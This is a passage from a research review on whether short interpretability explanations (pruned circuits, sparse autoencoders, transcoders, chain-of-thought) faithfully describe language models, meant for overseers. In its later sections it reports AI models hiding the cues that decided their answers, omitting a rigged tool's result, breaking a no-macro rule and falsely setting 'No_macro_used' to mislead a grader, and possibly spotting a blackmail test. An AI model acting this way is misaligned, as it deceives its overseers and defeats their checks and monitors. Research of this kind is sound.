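Comparing counts between layers is even harder, because later layers contain the results of earlier layers' computation. Inception v3 needed 9% of a photograph's pixels, while ResNet-50 usually needed one feature from its last layer. That one feature may depend on thousands of pixels, so the comparison doesn't show that ResNet-50 is the simpler network. In the extreme case, if an analyst treated each class's final score as a feature, nearly every decision would have a count of one.

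Counts from different dictionaries are comparable only if the analyst can match their features. Ghosh and colleagues could closely match only a minority of features, even between dictionaries for the same layer of the same model. With many autoencoders, the researcher also sets the average number of active features before training. Differences in dictionary size make comparison harder still, because each feature in a larger dictionary takes more bits to identify.

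Comparisons within one model are more promising, provided the unit, the search and the form of ablation stay the same. In the original vision transformer, classes with larger circuits lost more accuracy when Zhang later pruned 90% of the weights. The rank correlation was about 0.4, and the association remained after Zhang controlled for six other factors, including the model's uncertainty and its earlier accuracy on the class. The classes also depended on weights in their circuits. When Zhang pruned a model by 70% without retraining, restoring the lost weights in each class's circuit undid up to 93% of the damage, while restoring the same number elsewhere undid at most 42%. Circuit size therefore gave some information about which decisions were fragile, as the VeriX+ counts did, but Zhang did not test whether it could distinguish good reasons from bad ones.

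## Small circuits that misdescribed the model

The bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues found passed a hard test by correctly predicting that the full model would make errors on long lists. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated their work on other tasks and found small, readable circuits that failed the same kind of test.

### A replication with simple stories

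Drori trained four two-layer transformers on simple stories. One was dense, and the other three were sparse, with between 1 in 500 and 1 in 64 of their weights nonzero. He then used a close copy of the original pruning search to find circuits for three tasks.

| Task | Example | The model has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | "when leo ran to the beach," | "he" or "she" |
| Two names | "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" | "him" or "her" |
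| Questions | "why do you want that key" | question mark or full stop |

The original finding mostly held up. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on the first two tasks. On the third task, two of the three sparse models did, by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked easy to read. In the circuit for questions, an attention head gives more weight to earlier words and copies a positive value from words like "do" and a negative one from pronouns like "you". "Do you" therefore gives a positive total and "you do" a negative one, so a positive total indicates a question.

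Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task. The model had to write "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". There is no reason for a model trained on stories to contain a mechanism for this, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with a loss below 0.05, equivalent to a probability above 95% for the required word. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The nonsense circuit was about three times as large, which is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still small, and someone who saw only that circuit would probably have accepted it as a real mechanism.

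The search is as unconstrained here as it was with the fragments of photographs. A model with 10,000 nodes would have more than $10^{87}$ possible sets of 30 nodes, and the prompts used only ten names.

Circuits for the real tasks also misdescribed the model. In the full model, one attention head attends from the end of a pronoun prompt to the name. Pruning removed every node that controls where this head attends, so in the circuit it spread its attention evenly over the whole prompt. The head still worked because the only values left for it to copy were strong on names and very weak elsewhere. A reader of the circuit would have concluded that the model doesn't need to find the name, but finding it is an important part of what the model does.

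Some nodes had different meanings in the pruned circuit and the full model. One had negative activations on female names in the pruned circuit and positive activations on male names in the full model. Another tracked the gender of the first name in the pruned circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of the prompt didn't depend on that name at all. A third distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned circuit. Labels based on how these nodes behaved in the pruned circuit would have been wrong for the full model.

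A node can change in this way because it computes its activation from other nodes, and pruning removes most of those. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi, 2026) reports a more extreme case in GPT-2, which has a well-studied circuit of 26 attention heads for choosing the right name in a sentence. Faumi left all 26 heads in place and removed 30% of the model's MLP neurons, choosing them by the size of their weights. A list of the circuit's heads would have been unchanged, but the heads that normally promote the right name began to count against it, and accuracy fell to 17.7%, far worse than guessing between the two names.

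### Two rules that agree until the names match

The strongest evidence comes from the task with two names. Every prompt Drori used for pruning had one male and one female name, so two different rules gave the right answer.

| First name | Second name | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him |
| Rita | Alex | her | her |
| Leo | Alex | him | her |

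The first rule is correct, but the second works only when the names differ in gender. The last row shows how to tell the two apart. Drori tested the full model on prompts with two names of the same gender, and it was right 81% of the time, compared with 89% on the ordinary prompts. If the model had relied on the second rule, it would have got nearly all the same-gender prompts wrong.

Drori ran the pruning search 100 times on this model, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. Of these, 77 met the target loss of 0.15. Many of the 77 circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the names had the same gender, so they had kept only the second rule. He shows these circuits as a large spike at zero in a chart but doesn't give an exact number.

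An analyst who ran the search once and got one of these circuits would have had a short, readable explanation that reproduced the model's answers on every kind of prompt used to find it. She would have reported that the model uses a narrow heuristic, guessing the pronoun from the wrong person's name. People hope small counts will expose heuristics like this, but the model did not rely on this one.

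The second rule might still have a weak influence in the full model, which would fit the drop from 89% to 81%. The circuit would then resemble the explanation that lists an applicant's income and leaves out her postcode, because it would give a real ground for the decision but not the only one. But here the model follows the omitted rule when the two rules conflict, so the explanation gets the model's behaviour wrong as well as its workings.

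### Why removing parts can mislead

One cause is that removed parts can cancel each other out. Suppose a network adds up points and refuses anyone with a total above zero. An applicant gets 1 point for her postcode, 5 for her low income and −5 for having no debts, so her total is 1 and the network refuses her. An analyst who removes income and debts together still gets a total of 1, and reports that the postcode alone explains the refusal. But if the analyst removes only income, the total falls to −4 and the network approves the application. The decision therefore depends on income too, and the postcode is not a sufficient set.

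A search over a large network can select groups of important nodes whose effects cancel in just the way that meets the search's objective. A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition reported seeing similar behavior in that work, and argued that removing enough nodes from a large network can produce almost any result.

Another cause is layer normalisation, the rescaling step that also affected Zhang's comparison of circuits. Suppose twenty nodes each add 1 unit in favour of "she", and the activations as a whole have size 40. Normalisation divides by the size, so the next step receives a signal of 20/40, or 0.5. If pruning leaves only two of those nodes and shrinks the activations to size 4, the signal is 2/4, which is also 0.5. The signal then appears to depend on only two nodes, although twenty contribute to it in the full model.

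Drori confirmed that activations were smaller in the pruned models. When he made the pruned model divide by the full model's activation sizes, so that two nodes in the example would give only 2/40, it took much larger circuits to reach the same loss. These circuits weren't reliably more faithful. On same-gender names, they did better in one sparse model and worse in another. Drori had tuned the search separately for each model, and he notes that one set of settings may have been unlucky.

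Zhang used a one-sided version of this fix in vision transformers, dividing by the full model's size or the pruned model's, whichever was larger. Without that limit, agreement between the full model and its circuits fell from 0.78 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhang also notes that a search that rewards the correct answer, as Drori's did, favours circuits that correct the model's mistakes, whereas an explanation of the model should reproduce them.

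The size of a circuit also depends on the value that replaces a removed node. Drori set removed nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits than the averages that Gao and colleagues had used. For pronouns, the circuit had about 10 nodes with zeros and about 100 with averages. He now thinks the larger circuits may have been more faithful. Another commenter generally found that averages gave smaller circuits than zeros, so an analyst can't assume that either choice is the cautious one.

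Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) had already found this sensitivity in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, where scores for published circuits shifted a lot with seemingly minor changes in the form of ablation. Part of the reason is that the replacement value changes what the ablation tests. They explain that setting nodes to zero tests how the model completes the whole task, including working out that a name should come next. Replacing nodes with their averages over prompts from the task keeps that information, so it tests only how the model picks the right name.

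Li and Janson (2024) went further in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, replacing each removed part with the constant that gives the pruned model the lowest loss. They argue that this is the natural way to measure how much a part matters, and it produced smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier methods. A constant can't carry information about the particular input, so it can't do the task by itself. But Drori switched to zeros for the same two benefits, and his experience is a reason not to treat a smaller circuit with lower loss as a better explanation.

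### Removing parts at random or with an adversary

Drori criticizes the pruning method and says his results have little bearing on whether sparse training is a good idea. Sparse models may have simpler mechanisms that a better search would find. His results also don't show that the circuits Gao and colleagues published are wrong, since those came from averages, and at least one led to a correct prediction about unusual inputs. He suggests finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the search to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones.

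The commenter who works on parameter decomposition suggested testing circuits with random and adversarial removals, as Bushnaq and colleagues do when they decompose a model's parameters. Each piece of the network has an importance $g$ between 0 and 1, and the test runs the piece at strength

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r,$$

where $r$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with $g = 1$ always stays fully on. A piece with $g = 0$ may take any strength, and the output should stay the same regardless. Ordinary pruning checks only the case where $r$ is 0 for every piece.

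Random values of $r$ are a much weaker test than values chosen by an adversary. Suppose a circuit leaves out 100 pieces, of which 50 push the output up by 0.1 each and 50 push it down by 0.1 each. Removing all of them changes nothing. Tossing a coin to decide whether to remove each one typically shifts the output by about 0.5. An adversary who removes only the 50 that push down shifts it by 5.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared these tests on the sentence "The princess lost her crown". Their small language model gives "her" a probability of 58.6% after "The princess lost". The last three columns show the probability of "her" when the other pieces are all turned off, set to random strengths, or controlled by an adversary.

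| How the search removed pieces | Pieces kept | All off | Random | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 6 | 89.5% | 96.9% | Below 0.05% |
| At random | 14 | Not given | Not given | Below 0.05% |
| At random and by an adversary | 150 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 44.3% |

The six-piece circuit is easy to follow. Four pieces carry the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The circuit also works on a sentence about a lady. The same two pathways are the strongest in the circuit of 150, so the short explanation describes real pathways, but it leaves out the pieces that hold back other predictions. One clue is that the six pieces are much more confident than the model, 89.5% against 58.6%, and an explanation that performs a task better than the model must have left out something that affects the model.

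Random removal didn't solve the problem here, since the 14 pieces it selected failed against the adversary just as badly. The 150-piece circuit did far better, but it is also incomplete, because its 44.3% is well short of 58.6%.

The adversary may be too strong. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a whole decomposition, they make the adversary use the same removals for every input in a batch, so that it can't exploit harmless noise in any one input. With a single sentence, this protection is missing, so some of the 150 pieces may be there only to resist an unrealistic attack.

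A second example doesn't depend on how harsh the adversary is. The model has to close an angle bracket after "< u , v", and it gives the right symbol a probability of 54.7%. When the researchers removed the output of one attention layer from the full model, the probability fell to 1.5%, so the model needs that layer. They then removed the same layer's output from a circuit of 158 pieces. With everything outside the circuit switched off, the probability stayed at about 100%, which would suggest the layer is irrelevant. With an adversary controlling the outside pieces, it fell to 2.1%, close to the full model's 1.5%.

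### Explanations that stop matching on other inputs

Published circuits for larger models have similar weaknesses. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the inputs on which each of three well-known circuits differed most from the full model. On these inputs, the circuits for choosing a name and for completing code documentation failed to behave like the model. An average over many prompts can hide such failures.

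A high faithfulness score may not even be a good guide to which parts are safe to remove. *CircuitKIT* (2026) ranks a model's parts in ten ways and prunes the model according to each ranking. The rankings with higher faithfulness scores tended to preserve less of the model's accuracy (rank correlation −0.78). When the researchers cut off a circuit for refusing harmful requests from the computation around it, the model's behaviour flipped towards complying. A score that can't go below zero would record this reversal as an ordinary failure, so an overseer would not learn that the circuit did the opposite of what its label described.

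Sparse autoencoders and transcoders carry a related risk because their features belong to a simplified stand-in for part of the model. The stand-in is trained to match the model on ordinary text and may not match it elsewhere. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a request about culturing a pathogen. The request's strongest features describe pathogens, so an auditor relying on them would block it. After a small change of wording, the strongest features describe workplace culture, and the auditor would allow the request.

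One test compared the 20 strongest features before and after a single word was replaced by a synonym. The average overlap across layers corresponds to about 11 of the 20 for an autoencoder on GPT-2 and about 17 or 18 for one on Gemma 2 2B. When a language model rewrote the whole sentence, the figures were roughly 5 and 14. The lists of top features for two wordings can therefore be equally short but have little in common.

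Some of this instability comes from the model itself. GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-word substitutions, and a faithful explanation should change when the computation does. Stability alone is also easy to fake, as Ladner and Althoff point out, because a stand-in that always listed the same harmless features would be perfectly stable but useless.

### Certifying that an autoencoder matches the model

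Ladner and Althoff therefore try to prove how closely the stand-in follows the model. For an autoencoder, they look for the smallest $\delta$ such that

$$\lVert h - \mathrm{SAE}(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta$$

for every activation vector $h$ in a region that covers the paraphrases of a sentence. No entry of the reconstruction can then be wrong by more than $\delta$. This is the same kind of guarantee as a verified sufficient set, and it has the same difficulty with scale, so they check one layer at a time instead of following a paraphrase through the whole model.

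In GPT-2, the errors were larger in later layers, so large that Ladner and Althoff doubt the features still support a meaningful interpretation. Retraining one autoencoder with the verifier in mind cut the proven error by about 90% and the number of active features by 81%, a rare case where a shorter explanation was also a closer match. But of the 20 strongest features, only two or three were certain to stay among the strongest under every paraphrase in the region.

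Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, certify predictions instead of activations. They replace the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, run the rest of the model as usual, and measure how much worse it predicts text. Leaving out corrections for the limited sample, their bound is

$$R(M) \le R(P) + \epsilon + \Delta\eta.$$

Here $R(M)$ is the original model's average loss, $R(P)$ is the loss of the version with the autoencoder, and $\epsilon$ is the average gap between the two on the same text. The last term covers inputs that need features absent from an earlier calibration sample, where $\eta$ is how often such inputs occur and $\Delta$ is the most such an input can add to the loss. The certificate is informative if the bound is lower than the loss from treating every token as equally likely, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B.

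| Layer of Llama-3-8B | Lowest possible bound, in bits | Same top prediction as the model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26.29 | 0.8% |
| 16 | 17.05 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 12.52 | 36.2% |
| 30 | 7.17 | 67.0% |

No amount of test data could produce an informative certificate for the four layers they tested from 4 to 16. The later layers passed because their autoencoders were more accurate and the remaining computation amplified the errors less. In GPT-2, the choice of layer made little difference. The test kept only the largest features for each token. Some autoencoders are not meant to run this way and might do better under their usual settings.

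An autoencoder can pass without matching the model closely. At layer 20, the certificate is informative even though the version with the autoencoder disagrees with the model about the most likely next token nearly two-thirds of the time. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also say they certify only predictive accuracy, so a certificate doesn't show that a feature labelled "low income" means low income, or that the model uses it. A failed certificate is more useful to an overseer, since a count of features at layer 4 of this model would describe a version that hardly ever predicts the same next token as the model.

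### Checks for a small explanation

Running the search on a nonsense task shows how small a circuit it can find when there is nothing to explain. The analyst keeps the model and settings the same but asks for answers that the model has no basis for giving. In Drori's experiment, this search found a circuit of about 30 nodes. A 30-node circuit for a real task would therefore have been no evidence of a real mechanism, while a 10-node circuit is at least smaller than the baseline.

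Repeating the search with different random seeds can show that it has more than one answer. If the search finds each of two rules half the time, the chance that five runs all find the same one is 1 in 16. The analyst should compare the circuits' predictions rather than their lists of parts, because the lists vary anyway. In Zhang's vision transformer, two runs with identical settings disagreed on about 3% of the nodes, or more than 2,000. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because the runs share settings and may share a bias.

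New inputs are most useful when rival explanations make different predictions about them. Same-gender names worked because someone had thought of the second rule and could see where it would fail. More prompts like the original ones would not have exposed it. Even if an explanation matches the model's answers on every new input, the model may reach those answers by a different method. Lange describes two models that multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their answers never differ, so telling them apart requires looking inside. For the same reason, comparing answers could fail to reveal that a transcoder computes in one step what the model computes in several.

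To test necessity, the analyst goes back to the full model, removes the circuit and checks that the decision changes, as Gao and colleagues did. She then looks for parts outside the circuit whose removal also changes the decision. Drori tried this by listing the 20 or so nodes whose removal did the most damage, and every circuit he examined lacked many of them. He doesn't consider this conclusive, because he suspects that many of the missing nodes only keep the activations in their normal range and have nothing to do with names or pronouns.

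These tests require actual removals, or a good estimate of their effect. Researchers often pick out features because they are active when a behaviour occurs, but Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that this is a poor guide to what removing a feature will do. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Removing the feature that a standard importance test ranked first hardly changed this, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. They chose this example as an illustration, but the pattern held across four models. Predictions based on correlation got the direction of a removal's effect right in only 17% to 35% of cases. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each activation, were right in 91% to 97%. Gradients take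 only one extra pass through the model per prompt, so an analyst can use them to screen thousands of features, then test the most promising ones by removing them.

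## Hidden reasoning and explanations that leave steps out

A model may write a long argument for an answer that a single cue determined. Conversely, an analyst may give a short explanation that leaves out the several steps the model took to reach a decision.

### Long arguments for answers that one cue decided

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for written steps that justify an answer the model had already settled on. Researchers usually test for this by removing a cue from the prompt. If the answer changes, the model's explanation should mention the cue.

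In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran two tests of this kind on Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. In one, the models answered multiple-choice exam questions that included a cue pointing to one option. The cue could be a professor's opinion, a tick beside the option, a comment marking it as correct, a user's memory from school, or a claim that the model had chosen it before. In the other, the models judged whether the writer of an online post had behaved badly, after the user had given their own verdict.

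The researchers then asked each model why it had given its answer, and a second model judged whether the reply attributed the answer to the cue. For each model and test, they used 150 cases in which the cue had changed the answer and 150 in which it had not. They also asked Claude Opus to explain the same answers from the transcript. The table shows how often the models' own explanations and Claude Opus's explanations attributed the answer to the cue.

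| Who explained the answer | Verdicts, cue mattered | Verdicts, cue didn't matter | Exams, cue mattered | Exams, cue didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| Claude Opus, about Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 90% | 43% |
| Claude Opus, about Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 100% | 91% | 36% |

The smaller model therefore left out the deciding cue 99% of the time on verdicts and 91% of the time on exam questions. The larger model left it out 100% of the time on verdicts and 62% of the time on exam questions. Both models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the rates may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

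Claude Opus attributed every verdict to the user's opinion, and was wrong half the time. The explanation "It agreed with the user" is equally short whether it is true or false, so an overseer can't tell which from its length.

The models' reports also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked Qwen3-8B whether its answer would change without the hint, it answered yes at least 99% of the time, even when the answer would have stayed the same. Training it on the measured results of thousands of prompt edits made these reports more accurate. It then answered yes for 82% of the verdicts that depended on the user's opinion and 9% of those that did not. On exam questions, the figures were 83% and 53%. When the researchers instead trained it to write full explanations, its explanations named the user's opinion as a cause for 84% of the verdicts that depended on it and 82%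 of those that did not.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that lets a reader predict the models' answers to altered questions. In one example, the trained model argues for "yes", then writes that it is deferring to the user and answers "no". In another, it follows a fake comment that points to the wrong answer to a physics question, though it writes that this answer "seems wrong physically". In both cases, an overseer needs the sentence about the cue the model followed, no matter how many other steps the reasoning includes.

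Planted cues are an easy case, though. Karvonen and colleagues report that this method gained 35 percentage points with planted cues but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. Hase and Potts also give an example without a planted cue, in which a model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. The model cited location as a key factor in its reasoning, but its answer to an edited version of the problem suggested that it hardly relied on location.

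### Deciding factors that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues also built CHIVE, a system for finding deciding factors in ordinary use. It runs a model 30 times on each of many prompts, mostly from real conversations, and another model looks for unexpected behaviour. An investigating agent then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how much each edit changes the rate of that behaviour.

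In one example, the function `randomNum(max, min)` multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With `max` set to 10 and `min` set to 2, it returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B usually traced these steps correctly but then gave the range as 2 to 9. Renaming the two parameters changed how often it made this mistake.

| Parameter names | Wrong range given |
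|---|---|
| max, min | 87% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
| range, offset | 20% |
| a, min | 17% |
| multiplier, offset | 10% |
| max, offset | 7% |
| a, b | 3% |

The mistake was just as common when the agent removed the rest of the program, so the function with its two original names is enough to cause it. The error depends on two features if each name counts separately, or one if the feature is "names that suggest limits". Neither count is suspicious, because a correct answer could also depend on two features, the multiplication and the addition. The features themselves reveal the mistake, since a parameter's name has no effect on what a program computes.

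The researchers picked out other cases that also depended on a single phrase. A user's line "I'm hooked on being accepted" turned a comedy into a story of psychological decline, while "I love being accepted" left it a comedy. An instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold" led a model to help an employee secretly bypass a safety review. The second case is far more serious, but both would get the same count.

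CHIVE probably makes single causes look more common than they are. The agent searches for edits with large effects, so it would find little to report for a behaviour that depends on twenty small influences.

### How a transcoder can skip a step

A short explanation can leave out steps of a longer computation because of the tool that produced it. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP block. A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature that reads from one layer write to that layer and every later one, with a separate decoder for each. Researchers adopted this design because the same concept often persists through many layers, and listing it once makes a circuit much smaller. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, found that the design can also make a circuit smaller by leaving out steps of the computation.

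They set the weights of a small two-layer network by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. Its four inputs are each +1 or −1, and it computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

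ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, then $e = 1$ and $f = 0$. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, both neurons are zero. The sum $e+f+g+h$ is therefore the number of pairs that differ. The second layer computes

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but it never used a second-layer feature. Four of its first-layer features each recognised one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer at once. Four others detected matching pairs and cancelled the corresponding values. Together, these eight features formed a lookup table. The real network could no longer produce the answer when the researchers removed its second-layer neuron, but a reader of the transcoder's circuit would conclude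 that the network goes straight from the inputs to the answer. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, recovered both steps.

#### Why a sparsity penalty rewards the shortcut

Training a transcoder minimises its reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features. Take an input for which the expression is true:

1. The transcoder has to reproduce the first layer's output, so it needs at least one active first-layer feature.
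2. To follow the network's own route, it also needs an active feature in the second layer, which adds to the penalty.
3. Alternatively, it can give a first-layer feature a second decoder that writes the final answer. If the penalty depends only on the number of active features, this decoder is free.
4. Some penalties also grow with the size of the decoders, but they usually treat all of a feature's decoders as one long vector. Writing to $N$ layers with strength 1 then costs about $\sqrt{N}$, while $N$ separate features cost $N$. For nine layers, that is 3 instead of 9.
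5. Both routes give a perfect reconstruction, so the one with the smaller penalty wins.

The shortcut needs features for whole combinations of inputs because decoders can only add. If each differing pair added $w$ to the answer, one differing pair would give $w$ and two would give $2w$. These should equal 0 and 1, which no value of $w$ allows. The transcoder avoids this problem by using one feature for the whole combination. For the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$, the network uses three neurons, $e$, $g$ and $i$, while the transcoder uses one feature, so the count falls even though the network is the same.

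The toy model is weaker evidence that sparsity causes the problem than it first appears, because copying the network exactly would have been sparser on average. Over all 16 inputs, an average of 1.25 of the network's own neurons are active, compared with about two of the transcoder's features. The experiment does show that training can produce a lookup table with perfect outputs, and Lange and colleagues report that the second layer became inactive once the transcoder had enough features and sparsity pressure.

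*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a clearer example of sparsity as the cause. Its network takes the absolute value of each input separately. Olah repeated one data point, with 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere, in the transcoder's training data. Handling the three places separately takes three features, but the transcoder learned a single feature for the whole data point. How much it memorised the point depended on how often the point appeared multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty. Olah mostly fixed the problem by also training the transcoder to respond to small changes in the input as the network does. He describes these results as very preliminary.

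#### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

If cross-layer transcoders skip steps in language models, their early layers should account for an unusually large share of the computation. Lange and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small, where the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Ordinary transcoders trained under matching conditions had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions to the model's top prediction came from features in the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder. With ordinary transcoders, contributions were spread fairly evenly across layers.

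The two tools also gave different explanations of one prediction. Gemma predicts "sell" after the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT software licence. The cross-layer circuit suggests that the model has simply memorised the text. The ordinary circuit includes a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs, which works together with features for "sell" and related words.

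To test the verb features, the researchers used 20 new prompts with such lists and 20 without. The features were active in 11 of the prompts with lists and none of those without. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence that the researchers had made up. The cross-layer circuit had no counterpart to these features, so the results are good evidence that it left out a step the model represents. But nobody knows the model's true circuit, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer circuit could be right about this sentence and the ordinary one could include a step that the model doesn't take.

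An overseer who treats low counts as warning signs could therefore mistake several steps of ordinary reasoning for a memorised answer. She could also miss a hidden intermediate goal, because the circuit would connect the prompt directly to the output. Drori found that pruning can also create misleadingly small circuits, but the parts that remain come from the original model, whereas a transcoder can learn features for a computation the model never performs.

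One possible remedy is to penalise each decoder separately, so that writing to nine layers carries the same penalty as using nine features. Lange and colleagues had not tested this. A commenter who tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active features were spread over the layers. Breaking the connection between two layers of the original model is a more direct check for skipped steps. If the behaviour disappears but the circuit shows no intermediate step there, a step is missing from the circuit.

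### Finding unstated suspicions in a model's activations

Other tools look for hidden reasoning by translating activations into ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to do this together. One copy turns an activation vector $h$ into a text $z$, and the other turns $z$ back into a vector $\hat{h}$. Training minimises

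$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 ,$$

so the text has to carry enough information to rebuild the activation. The finished versions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to replace it and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the text the tool produced from its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

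Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed this, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should make a model more or less suspicious. They compared tests with real use, made test scenarios more realistic, and steered the model by adding a vector to its activations. Signs of suspicion in the translated text rose and fell as expected, even where the model's own reasoning hardly ever mentioned a test. The tool also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

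A count would probably not have flagged the blackmail test. The model might have held back because it suspected a test, or because it would not blackmail anyone. If either reason alone were enough, a search could return only the reassuring one, that the model would not blackmail anyone. An analyst would have to suppress the suspicion and rerun the test to find out whether it mattered. Anthropic has steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against this kind of awareness, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) presents that work as a model for making interpretability useful.

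In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line in the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without that line, it always gave an odd number. The researchers then edited the translated text to describe a penalty instead of a reward, turned the edit into a steering vector and added it at one position in the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. A single cue decided the answer in this experiment, but the same would be true if the user had asked for an even number.

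In a third case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different answer. A separate analysis of its features found that one for "ends in 91", which the model had computed before using the tool, outweighed one for "ends in 92". The same feature would support the answer 491 in an honest calculation. The model's fault was leaving this discrepancy out of its report, and a count of the concepts behind the number 491 would not cover that omission.

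The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a more troubling omission, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also discuss. The model had instructions not to use macros, but it used one anyway and added a line to its script setting "No_macro_used" to true. Text translated from its activations described this as a way to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing of the kind. An overseer could have caught the false statement by reading the script, but the translated text suggested a reason for it.

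### How laboratories use these tools and where they fail

Laboratories are more interested in such tools because written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. His team at Anthropic has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

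The translated text often includes false details, which is one reason for caution. For a passage about Korean historical records, it included a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often right than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several positions in the text. They could check this only for claims about the passage, because there is no such check for claims about what the model was thinking.

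Karvonen and colleagues tested whether reading a model's activations helps predict the effect of a prompt edit. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimated whether a proposed edit would change the model's behaviour, with or without one of three tools: text translations of activations, a model trained to answer questions about activations, or a list of the strongest sparse autoencoder features. None of the tools improved its predictions for Qwen3-8B or Gemma-3-27B. The tools usually picked up both the cue in the prompt and the behaviour, but among the edits that did change behaviour, the text translations explicitly linked the two only 0.6% of the time.

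Similar tools have done better at finding behaviours that researchers trained into a model. Agents with text translations found the root cause of one model's misbehaviour more often than agents without them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. An auditor has no such original to compare against when a mistake occurs naturally, like the one about `max` and `min`.

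Some newer tools are meant to capture the intermediate steps that a cross-layer transcoder can skip. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method for reading which concepts a model represents in its middle layers. In their tests, it recovered intermediate values in the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. An analyst still has to change those values and see whether the answer changes. Running this kind of test on factors in the prompt is already affordable, at about one or two dollars for a complete CHIVE investigation.

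## What people conclude from short explanations

Removal tests can show an investigator which features matter, but she still has to read the result and act on it. In experiments, short explanations have sometimes helped people predict a model's next decision. They have had little effect on how much people rely on the model and have not, by themselves, led people to notice its faults.

### Predicting what a model will do

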